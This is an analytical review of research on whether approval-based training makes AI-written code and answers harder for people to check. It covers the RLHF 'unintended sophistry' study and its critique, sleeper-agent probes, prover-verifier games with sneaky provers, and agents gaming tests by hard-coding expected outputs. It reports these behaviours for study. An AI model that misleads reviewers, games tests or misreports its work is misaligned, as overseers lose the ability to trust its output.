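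Adding tests is not always the best remedy. *CodeContests+* (2025) compares a new set of tests for contest problems with an older one, using 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. A version of the new set with a quarter as many tests as the older one classified the submissions considerably more accurately. Part of the gain came from eliminating invalid inputs, which many of the older tests contained, so the result is weaker evidence that the new inputs were well chosen. Reviewers can also write tests with invalid inputs, as some did in the practice phase of Wen and colleagues' experiment.

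A good test should therefore accept correct programs as well as reject wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) aims to measure both for the tests that coding agents write while they work, across 619 tasks. The usual standard is that a test should fail on the faulty code and pass on the official fix. *SWEPatchTest* points out that a test that meets this standard may still reject a different correct fix or accept a wrong one.

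Wrong programs that pass the easy tests are not new. Codeforces, a website for programming contests, reports the number of the first test a submission fails, so a program that fails on the fifth test has passed four. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) uses this number to sort wrong human-written programs by difficulty, on the grounds that a later failure generally points to a more complex error. Wen and colleagues' training may have raised the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the easy tests.

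### Code that is harder to read

When a wrong program passes a reviewer's tests, she may still find the fault by reading the code, if it is easy to read. Wen and colleagues argue that approval training made this harder. They found that the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity than those from the model without this training.

In the sum-to-zero puzzle, the earlier model's program put its whole decision into a short helper function, a named piece of code that does one part of the job, called `check`. The program first sorts the list, and `check` then looks only at the two values at the ends of the stretch and returns yes if they cancel out. For the list −1, 1, 1, it returns yes for the stretch covering all three numbers because the end values cancel, even though the numbers add up to 1. A reader who knows what the function is supposed to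 decide can see that it ignores the values in between. The trained model's program for the same puzzle had no helper functions. It sorted the questions into a new order, kept a running total, and answered the questions inside a loop nested in another loop. It never put the answers back into the questions' original order.

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent routes through a program. If we draw a single routine as a diagram with *N* blocks of code and *E* arrows between them, its complexity is

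*E* − *N* + 2.

For ordinary code, cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points plus one, counting each "if" and each loop as a decision. A program that runs straight from top to bottom scores 1. The earlier model's parallel-lines program scores 6 and the trained model's scores 12. (Some tools also count each "and" and "or", which raises both figures.) The two measures that Wen and colleagues use can overlap. If a tool averages the score over a program's functions, moving a few lines into a helper function lowers the average even if the total number of decisions stays the same.

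Wen and colleagues' explanation works because the two mechanisms combine. Reviewers who could not follow the logic put their effort into tests, and the tests passed. Harder code alone would not explain the approvals, because a reviewer who can't follow a program has a reason to doubt it, and "unsure" counted as a rejection in this experiment. If the explanation is right, reviewers would approve far fewer wrong programs with good tests, and fewer with the same easy tests if the code were clear.

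Cyclomatic complexity is a doubtful measure of how hard code is to understand. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) summarizes a study in which Scalabrino and colleagues gave 63 developers comprehension tasks on code snippets and compared their speed and accuracy with 121 measures. None of the measures correlated significantly with comprehension. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) reviews this and other attempts and concludes that most existing measures don't capture how easy code is to understand.

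The review did include exceptions, though. In one study, people concentrated less on code with higher cyclomatic complexity. In another, both cyclomatic complexity and the depth of nested blocks correlated significantly with students' performance on exam questions that asked them to trace code by hand. A reviewer would have had to do something close to tracing to check the parallel-lines program, so this result is probably better evidence of her difficulty than a general readability rating would be.

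In *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023), developers inspected and rated 12 Java classes (units of code). Cyclomatic complexity also modestly predicted how understandable they found the code, but not how severe they judged its problems to be. These ratings measure how hard the code felt, and a developer may rate code as clear and still misread it.

One problem is that a complexity score gives a single number for a whole program. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) draws on eye-tracking and brain-activity studies to argue that difficulty occurs in particular places, where readers concentrate their attention and effort. A long program with many simple branches could score high and be easy to follow, while a reader might get stuck on a single obscure line in a program with a low score. *GazePrinter* (2026) adds that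 the score is the same for every reader and every reading, although perceived complexity depends on the reader. An experienced contest programmer might recognize a familiar algorithm in a program that confuses someone else. Higher complexity scores therefore can't show that the trained model's programs were equally hard for all ten reviewers, or that they would be as hard for better ones.

The denser code may also have had a cause unrelated to reviewers. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll argue that bugs in the training setup account for much of the original result, and a limit on the length of the model's output could favour compact programs without helper functions. The training reward did not measure readability, so it could not have rewarded obscurity directly.

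### The errors reviewers look for first

Reviewers often began by looking for code that would fail on unusual inputs. A common example is an out-of-bounds error, in which a program tries to read an item that a list does not have. Wen and colleagues report, using two puzzles as illustrations, that the trained model's wrong programs were less likely to contain errors like this.

One problem is about a magician who shuffles cups. A bone starts at position 1 and moves whenever he swaps the cup above it, but if it is ever over a hole in the table, it falls in and stays there. The earlier model's program looks up a position in the list of holes and then tries to write to the next entry. Reviewers quickly noticed that the program crashes when that position is the last in the list, because there is no next entry.

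The trained model's program follows the bone from swap to swap and stops when it reaches a hole, but it checks for a hole only after a swap. If there is a hole at position 1, the bone should fall before anything moves. The program instead carries it along with the first swap, so with a hole at 1 and a single swap between positions 1 and 2, it prints 2 instead of 1. The logic otherwise looks sound, although searching a long list of holes after every swap could be slow. It passed both of the reviewers' tests. This program fits the description "subtly wrong" better than any other that Wen and colleagues print, because it follows the intended method and mishandles one starting condition.

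In the other puzzle, cinema tickets cost 25 rubles, and each customer in the queue holds a single note worth 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no money and must serve people in order, and the program has to decide whether he can always give change. The earlier model's program goes through a list called `b` and, when a customer has a large note, looks for change one and two places back, at `b[i-1]` and `b[i-2]`. Python numbers the first customer 0, so for that customer these positions are −1 and −2. Wen and colleagues write that this would cause an out-of-bounds exception and that reviewers recognized it easily.

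But Python does not treat −1 as out of bounds. The Python documentation's *5.3.2 Subscriptions* explains that Python adds the length of the list to a negative index, so `b[-1]` is the last item. Reedy, in *Add information about negative indexes to sequence datamodel doc*, gives the same rule for the language's other built-in sequences. Reading `b[-2]` in a queue of one person would still raise an exception, but the program never does this. It checks two places back only after finding a 25-ruble note one place back, and in a queue of one, `b[-1]` is the customer's own 100-ruble note. The program printed in the study therefore cannot crash in the way the study describes.

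The program runs normally but returns a wrong answer, which is worse for a hurried tester than a crash. If the first customer in a queue has a 50-ruble note and the second has a 25-ruble note, the correct answer is no, because the clerk has no change for the first customer. But the program looks one place back from the head of the queue, wraps round to the last customer, and uses her 25-ruble note as change before she has paid, so it answers yes.

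Reviewers who rejected this program because they expected a crash were right for the wrong reason, but they received full credit in the study. This makes the effect of skill harder to predict. A reviewer who knows Python's rule well might realize what wrapping round does and find the real fault, or she might dismiss the line as harmless because it doesn't raise an error and approve the program. A reviewer who knows the language less well would see a suspicious index and reject it. A telltale sign can help a reviewer even when she misdiagnoses the fault, so removing such signs could hurt weak and strong reviewers alike.

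The trained model's program for the queue counts 25-ruble notes and checks that a position exists before looking two places back. It looks more careful, and it passed five tests that the reviewers wrote. But it wrongly outputs yes for the two-person queue 25, 100, where the clerk has one 25-ruble note and owes 75. The position check partly causes this error. With only two customers, there is nobody two places back, so the program skips the comparison that would have produced a no. Without the check, Python would have wrapped round to the 100-ruble note, and the program would have reached the right answer by accident.

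### How far the examples support the explanations

The explanations rest on selected cases and on correlations. Wen and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the mechanisms and don't say how many of the missed programs each mechanism accounts for. The reviewers' written reasons help show what they noticed, but people don't always know what led them to a verdict. The comparison of helper functions and complexity covers many programs, but it shows only that code structure and the miss rate both changed after the same training.

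The first mechanism has the best support, because it follows directly from a reward for passing two easy tests, and reviewers could see their own tests succeed. The other two plausibly explain why reading the code did not make up for the weak tests. The results of training on the full set of tests cannot distinguish the three, since that training could have changed how programs handle easy inputs, how they are laid out and which errors they contain all at once. A more direct experiment would be to rewrite the trained model's wrong programs with clear names and helper functions, without changing what they compute, and see whether reviewers caught more of them. Giving another group of reviewers a few well-chosen inputs for the original programs would show how much of the gap better tests could close.

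## The dispute over the experiment's training setup

The dispute is over whether the training resembled ordinary RLHF closely enough for the results to apply to other models; nobody disputes the ten programmers' verdicts. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll had planned to build on Wen and colleagues' code, using AI feedback instead of human feedback, when they noticed odd behaviour and traced it to flaws in the setup. They suspect that these flaws explain much of the reported effect. If they are right, the experiment shows that faulty training can make a model's errors harder to catch, but not that approval training normally does.

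The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback clearly gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that this experiment measures how strong the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' judgements.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Most of the critique concerns the other half of the study, in which a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers with access to the story had three minutes to judge each answer. Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one on the preferences of people comparing chatbots on a public website. The miss rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second, while the model's accuracy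 barely improved.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll found that both reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received part of the story, but the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and the average story has about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still held enough information to settle the question, and it labeled 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples insufficient. Without that information, a model can only guess and then argue well for its guess. When they reran the original training, the resulting models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

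They then repaired the setup. They had to replace the original Llama 2 with a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not take in a whole story of average length. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered.

| Training run | Accuracy | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup, rerun | Fell slightly | Yes |
| New model and prompts, full stories | Rose from 49% to 72% | No |
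| New model and prompts, stories cut again | Little better than guessing | No |

The middle row is strong evidence that the missing text mattered, since accuracy rose above 70% only when both models could read the story. But the last row undermines the critique's summary, which claims that the missing text entirely explains why the original model gained reward while losing accuracy. That pattern did not return when the stories were cut again, so the new model or the new prompts must have helped remove it. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll did not test these two changes separately. Each run took eight large graphics processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

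Their criterion is also stricter than the original claim requires. They count a run as reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward) only if accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues argued that approval rose while correctness stayed roughly level, which is what they found for programs. None of the repaired runs included human reviewers, so it is unknown whether people would have found the new model's wrong answers easier to reject.

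### Cut problem statements and capped programs

The training settings for the programming task allowed 768 tokens for the problem and the program together and reserved 384 for the program, which left 384 for the problem statement. To see how many statements fit, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll added a marker to the end of each one, shortened the text to 384 tokens and checked whether the marker was still there. It was missing in roughly 30% of cases, but in their summary, they put the share at about 35% and don't explain the difference. Of the 2,165 problems used for reinforcement learning, that would be about 650 or 760 that the model could not read in full.

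Programs were limited to 384 tokens, which allows a few dozen lines of Python. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll found that some sample solutions in APPS exceed this limit. The limit could also have harmed the earlier stage of training, in which the model imitated reference solutions. If the training code shortened long solutions, the model may have learned to write incomplete programs. If it left them whole, the model may have learned to write programs that the limit later cut off. The released code doesn't include that stage, so the researchers could not tell which had happened.

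They suggest two ways the limits could have made the code harder to review. A model that loses reward whenever the cap cuts off its program may learn to write denser code. A model given a problem with the end cut off may add complicated logic for cases the missing text might mention.

These are hypotheses, because Fluri, Chandna and Carroll retrained no programming model and ran no human study. Their only test of a programming model measured the accuracy of the released starting model. In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the flaws accounted for most of the programming effect. In the later conference version, they are firmer about the study as a whole and call the bugs sufficient in themselves to threaten its conclusions. That judgement is easier to defend for the stories than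 for the programs.

### Whether the limits could explain the convincing code

The worst flaw in the story task was that a reward model without the story could not distinguish true answers from false ones. The programming task did not have this flaw because its reward came from running each program on two real tests. That reward always gave some measure of whether the code worked, even when the model was given only part of the problem.

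The output cap explains the drop in helper functions better than the more complicated branching. A program cut off by the cap usually fails, so the cap favours short programs. Helper functions and extra branches both take more tokens, so the cap should discourage both. But the trained model's wrong programs had more complicated branching than the earlier model's. In the parallel-lines puzzle, the trained model's program has 11 decision points and the earlier model's has 5.

 

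The truncated problem statements are a weaker explanation than they first appear. Contest problems usually open with the scenario and put the input format, output format and examples later, so truncation would often remove the details a program needs to print its answer correctly. A reviewer would catch such a program on her first test. Any extra logic the model might write to cover missing details would earn reward only if it helped with the two easiest tests, and those rarely involve unusual cases.

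Suppose a third of the problems used to calculate the miss rate had cut statements, and the flaw made errors harder to catch only on those. To produce the whole rise of 18.3 points, the miss rate on them would have had to rise by about 55 points, from around 30% to around 85%. That seems unlikely, but the calculation is rough because long problems may be over-represented among those that both models failed, and training on cut statements could have changed how the model wrote all its programs. Wen and colleagues could check directly by comparing the miss rates on problems that fit within the limit and problems that do not.

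### What the control adds

The control model, which Wen and colleagues rewarded only for passing every test, bears on the dispute too. They do not state its token limits. If they used the same settings, as seems likely for a control, the available evidence looks like this:

| Reward | Problem and program limited to 384 tokens each | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Two easiest tests | Miss rate up 18.3 points, correctness almost flat | Not tested |
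| All tests | Much smaller rise in miss rate, correctness up | Not tested |

Under that assumption, the control weakens the critique for code. A program that the cap cuts off fails under either reward, so both rewards favored compact code. Both models also received incomplete problem statements. If the limits alone made wrong code convincing, the control model's errors should have been about as hard to catch as the other model's. The control model also learned to solve more problems despite the limits, so they can't be the whole reason that correctness stayed flat under the two-test reward.

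The untested column still matters because the limits and the weak reward might have interacted. A model that can't read the whole problem may satisfy two simple tests more easily than it can work out a full solution. With the full text, it might solve more problems and so present fewer wrong programs as correct.

But longer limits may bring less improvement in the programming task than in the story task. Once the reward model had access to the story, it could score true answers above false ones, so accuracy became a good way to earn reward. Longer limits would not change the two-test rule, so a wrong program that passes both tests would still earn as much reward as a correct one.

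### The reply from Wen and colleagues

The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that the conference version leaves out. They reply that cutting text is common in popular reinforcement-learning software, including the library they used. They add that leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others cannot.

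This makes the limits more realistic, but not harmless. A developer who noticed that a third of the problems did not fit could simply have dropped the long problems, and the programming model could read far more than 768 tokens. A developer would have had even more reason to step in for the stories, since most of the questions had become impossible to answer.

Wen and colleagues also say that they deliberately made the supervision flawed. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate a person without time to check a long document, and based the programming reward on a person with little time to write tests. The argument is weak for the stories, because the study's own reviewers could consult the text. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll add that in the earlier research Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, judges who lacked the full story had other help, such as a tool that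 verified quotations. The argument is much stronger for programming, because the paper openly bases the two-test rule on reviewers' habits. But it does not justify the token limits, which have nothing to do with how people review code.

The reply calls the trained model a "model organism", meaning a model given a known flaw so that researchers can study it. A commenter on the post objected that the paper had presented its training as natural, and that other researchers had cited it on that understanding. The commenter also asked an AI model to search the code and reported possible errors in the PPO implementation, but had not verified them. Until someone verifies the reported errors, they add little to the case, particularly since the control model's correctness improved.

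### Intended and unintended sophistry

Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction that Wen and colleagues introduced between intended and unintended sophistry. They call misleading behaviour intended sophistry if researchers induced it through the reward, the training examples or the prompt. Their examples include a model explicitly told to deceive people, a model trained on examples of vulnerable code, and a model trained with brittle rewards designed to steer it towards known kinds of misbehaviour. Unintended sophistry arises without such steering, from training that developers would consider innocuous. Wen and colleagues present their own result as an example.

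Fluri, Chandna and Carroll think the result should count as an intended case, because the setup pushed the model so strongly towards persuasion. Wen and colleagues reply that they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that a reward a model can exploit does not by itself show intent, because otherwise training on human preferences would count as intentional too. They concede that intention is a spectrum and that people may reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

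Fluri, Chandna and Carroll challenge the claim that the training was standard, but the word "intended" obscures this. If the token limits were an accidental bug, nobody meant them to produce misleading code, so the behaviour was unintended. Whether the training was standard is a separate question, since an accident can produce very unusual training and a developer can deliberately choose a weak reward to save money. For predicting what reviewers will face, how often developers train models this way matters more than what the experimenters intended.

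### Whether two tests amount to human approval

The programming reward is the least standard part of the setup, and fixing the token limits would not change it. In their reply, Wen and colleagues describe some of their rewards as having "synthetic, deterministic flaws", and the two-test rule fits that description exactly. If a brittle reward made the earlier study a case of intended sophistry, it is hard to see why this study would not count as one too.

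They can point out that this flaw, by contrast, came from real reviewers, which makes the rule a reasonable stand-in for one part of human approval. The rule leaves out other things people respond to, such as clear names, helpful comments or a familiar layout. A reward model trained on thousands of verdicts might have favoured readable code, which might have made the trained model's errors easier to find, or more persuasive.

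Neither half of the study cleanly tests RLHF as developers usually practise it, because the reward models in one half did not see the story and the programming half used no human ratings. But developers also commonly reward models for writing code that passes tests, so the programming result may be relevant to those who never collect human ratings.

### A probe that caught one model and not the other

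Wen and colleagues also asked whether a probe that detects intended sophistry would work on their model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its output. Other researchers had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They recorded the model's activity as it processed the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and took the difference between the two. They then scored new outputs by how far the activity behind them pointed in the direction of that difference.

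This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple difference with a small neural network and tried many settings, but on their own approval-trained model even the best result was little better than guessing. Choosing the best of many settings favours the probe, which makes its failure more convincing.

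They conclude that intended and unintended sophistry may be inherently different, and that researchers should not assume a detector for one will work on the other. The warning is sound, but the result has a simpler explanation. A sleeper agent has to detect the trigger to change its behaviour, and a probe can pick up that internal change. A model that writes a wrong program because it can't solve the problem may have no internal sign that the program is wrong. The probe's failure is what we would expect if the approval-trained model was merely making mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.

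The result doesn't help settle the dispute over the training setup either. A model trained with a weak reward and full problem statements could make the same kind of mistake, and the probe might fail on it for the same reason.

### What survives for programming

Competent Python programmers with ten minutes and the ability to run code missed more of the errors in the later set of programs, however those programs were produced. A bug in the training code would not change which of their verdicts were wrong, so the rise in the miss rate still holds for the programs they reviewed. Those programs are also still a fair test of whether skill protects reviewers, although testing ten people of similar background can answer only part of that question.

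The explanation based on easy tests also holds up fairly well, since it depends on the two-test reward and not on the token limits. The finding about readability is more doubtful, because the cap could also explain the missing helper functions.

The critique most weakens the claim that standard RLHF causes an effect of this size. The 18.3-point rise comes from one small model, an unusually narrow reward and text limits that a careful developer would probably have changed, so it should not be used as an estimate for other models. Researchers could test how much the limits contributed by retraining the programming model with room for full statements and longer programs, keeping the two-test reward, and showing the results to new reviewers.

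## Whether other training makes output harder to check

The closest experiment on how other kinds of training affect human judgement comes from OpenAI and used grade-school mathematics instead of code. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people 45 seconds to judge each worked solution from models trained in different ways. Solutions became harder to judge when the reward depended only on the final answer, even though nobody had rewarded the model for convincing a reader.

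### Rewarding only the right answer

Kirchner and colleagues took a model from the GPT-4 family that had already had light training on mathematics, including human-written derivations, and trained it further on short word problems. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. They used PPO, the same algorithm as Wen and colleagues, and rewarded the model for a correct final answer. The model learned to solve many more problems, but its solutions grew longer as it began to work out each problem in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

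Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors to judge solutions from before and after this training. The contractors had to decide whether the whole solution was valid, without scratch paper, a calculator or a chatbot, and to guess if they ran out of time. Each worked for at most four hours. Their pay did not depend on accuracy, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were right. The researchers dropped four people whose verdicts were statistically no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgements.

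The contractors could reliably tell which of the starting model's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate when judging the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. The paper plots these accuracies without stating them in its text, but according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions.

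That figure combines misses with false alarms. The contractors saw roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so their error rate was about the average of the two rates. In a hypothetical case, errors could rise from 15% to 30% because the miss rate went from 15% to 45% while the false alarm rate stayed at 15%, or the other way round. A reader who can't follow a solution may well reject it even if it is correct, so the experiment shows that the solutions became less legible but doesn't establish that the contractors missed more incorrect ones.

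Wen and colleagues' control model, which they rewarded only for passing every test, produced a much smaller rise in misses than their two-test model did. The two studies' findings may conflict less than they seem to. In the mathematics experiment, only the final number earned reward, so the explanation that people judged was free to change. In the programming experiment, the tests ran the same text that the reviewers read. The reviewers also had ten minutes and could run the program, which works even on unreadable code. Correctness-only training might make checking only slightly harder for reviewers who test the code, but considerably harder for those who only read it.

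### A game between provers and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to train the model against a weaker verifier, a small language model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the large model's pretraining compute. The large model, or prover, must write solutions that the verifier scores highly, and its prompt determines whether they should be correct (the "helpful" role) or wrong (the "sneaky" role). The sneaky prompt contains instructions to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point the flaw out, so the resulting output is what Wen and colleagues call intended sophistry.

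Each round begins with the verifier. The researchers train a fresh copy on correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers, drawn from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, and the verifier learns to score the correct ones higher. They then hold it fixed and train a fresh prover on a separate set of problems. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem in one role. An automatic grader checks the answers, and the verifier scores the solutions. If *V*′ is a solution's score minus the batch average, the reward is:

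| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, score above average | *V*′ | −*V*′ |
| Wrong, score above average | −*V*′ | *V*′ |
| Either, score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

In the next round, the verifier's training set includes the new prover's solutions, so a trick that worked once should stop working.

The last row of the table means that a helpful prover loses a full point for a correct solution with a below-average score, but only half a point for a wrong solution with a *V*′ of 0.5. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put being convincing ahead of being right, because training went less well with a reward that put correctness first. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles under that reward, so a verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to check mathematics.

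The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. For a human reviewer, completeness corresponds roughly to a low false alarm rate, and soundness to a low miss rate on the most misleading code available.

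Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium with the verifier moving first. If a wrong solution could get a positive score, the sneaky prover would use it and the verifier would incur a loss, so a verifier with no losses gives no wrong solution a positive score. However, the proof assumes provers that can produce any solution, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium.

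### What people made of the solutions

Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and it solved substantially more problems. These results come from the main campaign, which had a 45-second limit. They are the best evidence that developers can train for legibility without human ratings, since the verifier was used in place of a human reader throughout.

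In an earlier pilot, ten people had one minute to judge each of the sneaky prover's solutions. They labelled a comparatively high share correctly, but this fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because people saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline, or practice could have made it look smaller than it was. A separate check with GPT-4 supports the idea that the flaws became subtler. In later rounds, the worst part of each wrong solution still scored very low, but the average score across all parts rose, so the error took up less of the solution.

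Two of OpenAI's examples use the problem about Shawna's father. In the first round, the sneaky solution finds that Shawna is 9 but gives five times 9 as 36. Anyone who checks the multiplication will catch the error. In the third round, the solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, gets 15 for Shawna's age, and computes five times 15 as 75. All the arithmetic is right, so a reader finds the mistake only by going back to the question. For the same reason, it is hard to catch the error in a program that correctly implements the wrong specification.

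The pilot also included provers rewarded only by the verifier's score, whether they were right or wrong, which is the part of the study closest to approval training. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly across three rounds. But this comparison included only trained provers and no untrained model, so it can't show whether the training misled people in the first place.

The method was sensitive to the size of the verifier. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover performed well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated into repeated filler. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

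### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the method produced half the performance gain of correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. A company that competes on benchmark scores would have an obvious reason to avoid this loss.

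Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution, and Kim and Lee tried this. They first trained a solver for correctness alone. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, without changing the answers. A sneaky translator supplied the misleading examples, and it received the true answer so that it could avoid giving it.

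| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the older way | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation reduced accuracy very little. The gap to the single prover probably overstates the benefit. Kim and Lee concede that their version of the older method did not let the model reason before it wrote its proof, which might have caused much of its poor score. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they ran no human study, and nobody else has tested whether people judge the translations more accurately.

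The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator had to write up those answers too. A clear layout might expose the mistake or make it more convincing. Kim and Lee's reward does little to encourage the translator to expose it. When the solver is wrong, a translation with a below-average verifier score gets −2, while one with an above-average score loses only its standardized score, which can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four translations. The translator therefore does best by being slightly more convincing than average, even when the answer is wrong.

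The idea is harder to apply to programs. A translator can copy the number that answers a mathematical problem, but a program's answer is everything it does, so the translator would have to rewrite the code without changing its behaviour. Checking this would take the thorough tests that were missing to begin with.

### What current coding models are rewarded for

Companies publish little about how they train coding models, but what they publish shows that they use both human preferences and automatic tests. OpenAI (2025) describes codex-1, the model behind its Codex coding agent, in an addendum to a system card, a document about a model's testing and safety. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks to train codex-1 to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences", follow instructions precisely, and run tests repeatedly until they passed. OpenAI does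 not specify in the addendum whether people, a reward model or another language model judged the style.

This combination could help or hurt a reviewer. Familiar style makes code easier to read, so a logic error may stand out more, but it also removes the oddities that prompt a reviewer to look twice. If the agent has already revised the code until it passed the project's tests, a reviewer who runs them again learns almost nothing new.

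Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described a purer case of training for approval. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing a key. In a simplified version of the reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, set out, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

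0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model should show it only if *p* is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The simplified version has no term for whether the code is correct.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of opportunities, and rejected fewer. The model seems mainly to have stopped showing suggestions that users would have rejected. These figures don't show whether the accepted code became more correct or only more acceptable.

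Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learns mostly in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes adding rewards based on users' responses and producing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. Neither measure can distinguish a correct edit from a wrong one that nobody has noticed. Composer receives feedback within about an hour of an edit, but many subtle faults take longer to surface.

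Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice and every attempted cheat becomes a bug report. This is persuasive for failures that users can see. One of the company's own examples was less visible. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and asking a clarifying question carried no penalty, so it increasingly asked questions instead of making risky edits. The company caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward. But a wrong edit that looks right produces no complaint and may not affect any measure the company tracks.

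Training on live reactions is in one respect closer to human approval than anything Wen and colleagues did, because the model can learn directly from what users let through. But Cursor's simulated environments and OpenAI's test runs also reward working code, and those tests are presumably more demanding than the two easiest available. Current coding models are therefore partly optimized for approval. None of these companies has published how much weight it gives to approval, or how much it uses language models as graders.

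### Code that games its tests

A model can also earn reward by making tests pass without solving the task. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes a typical case in which an agent opens the test file, finds the expected outputs and writes code that returns only those outputs. An agent can do the same with a worked example in the problem statement, without opening any file. The study doesn't count merely reading the tests as gaming.

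A program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may contain an ordinary mistake rather than a cheat. To tell the two apart, *Countdown-Code* (2026) had a monitor examine each solution alongside both sets of tests. The researchers trained models in a simple environment where cheating could earn reward, then gave them the programming tasks in HumanEval. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of confirmed cheats rose after fine-tuning for every model. It was highest for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model about the same size as Wen and colleagues', at 41% after reinforcement learning. The share of all attempts that were cheats may differ, because this figure excludes solutions that failed the visible tests. The result shows that cheating can spread to new tasks, but it doesn't estimate how often commercial models cheat.

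Commercial agents do game tests, though. *EvilGenie* (2025) found cases in all three agents it tried, even on problems with clear instructions, and far more on ambiguous ones. The rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. But models that solved more of the problems generally gamed tests less, so the researchers can't rule out that newer models just do it on harder tasks instead.

Cheating is easy to identify on impossible problems, because any "solution" that passes must be a cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's test results, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of impossible coding problems, and on 37.5% when the prompt told it not to. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, cheated on 37.5% and 20.0%, respectively. All four percentages are multiples of 2.5, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts. In that case, the models would differ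 by only three attempts without the extra instruction. Programmers rarely face impossible tasks, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models cheat in ordinary work.

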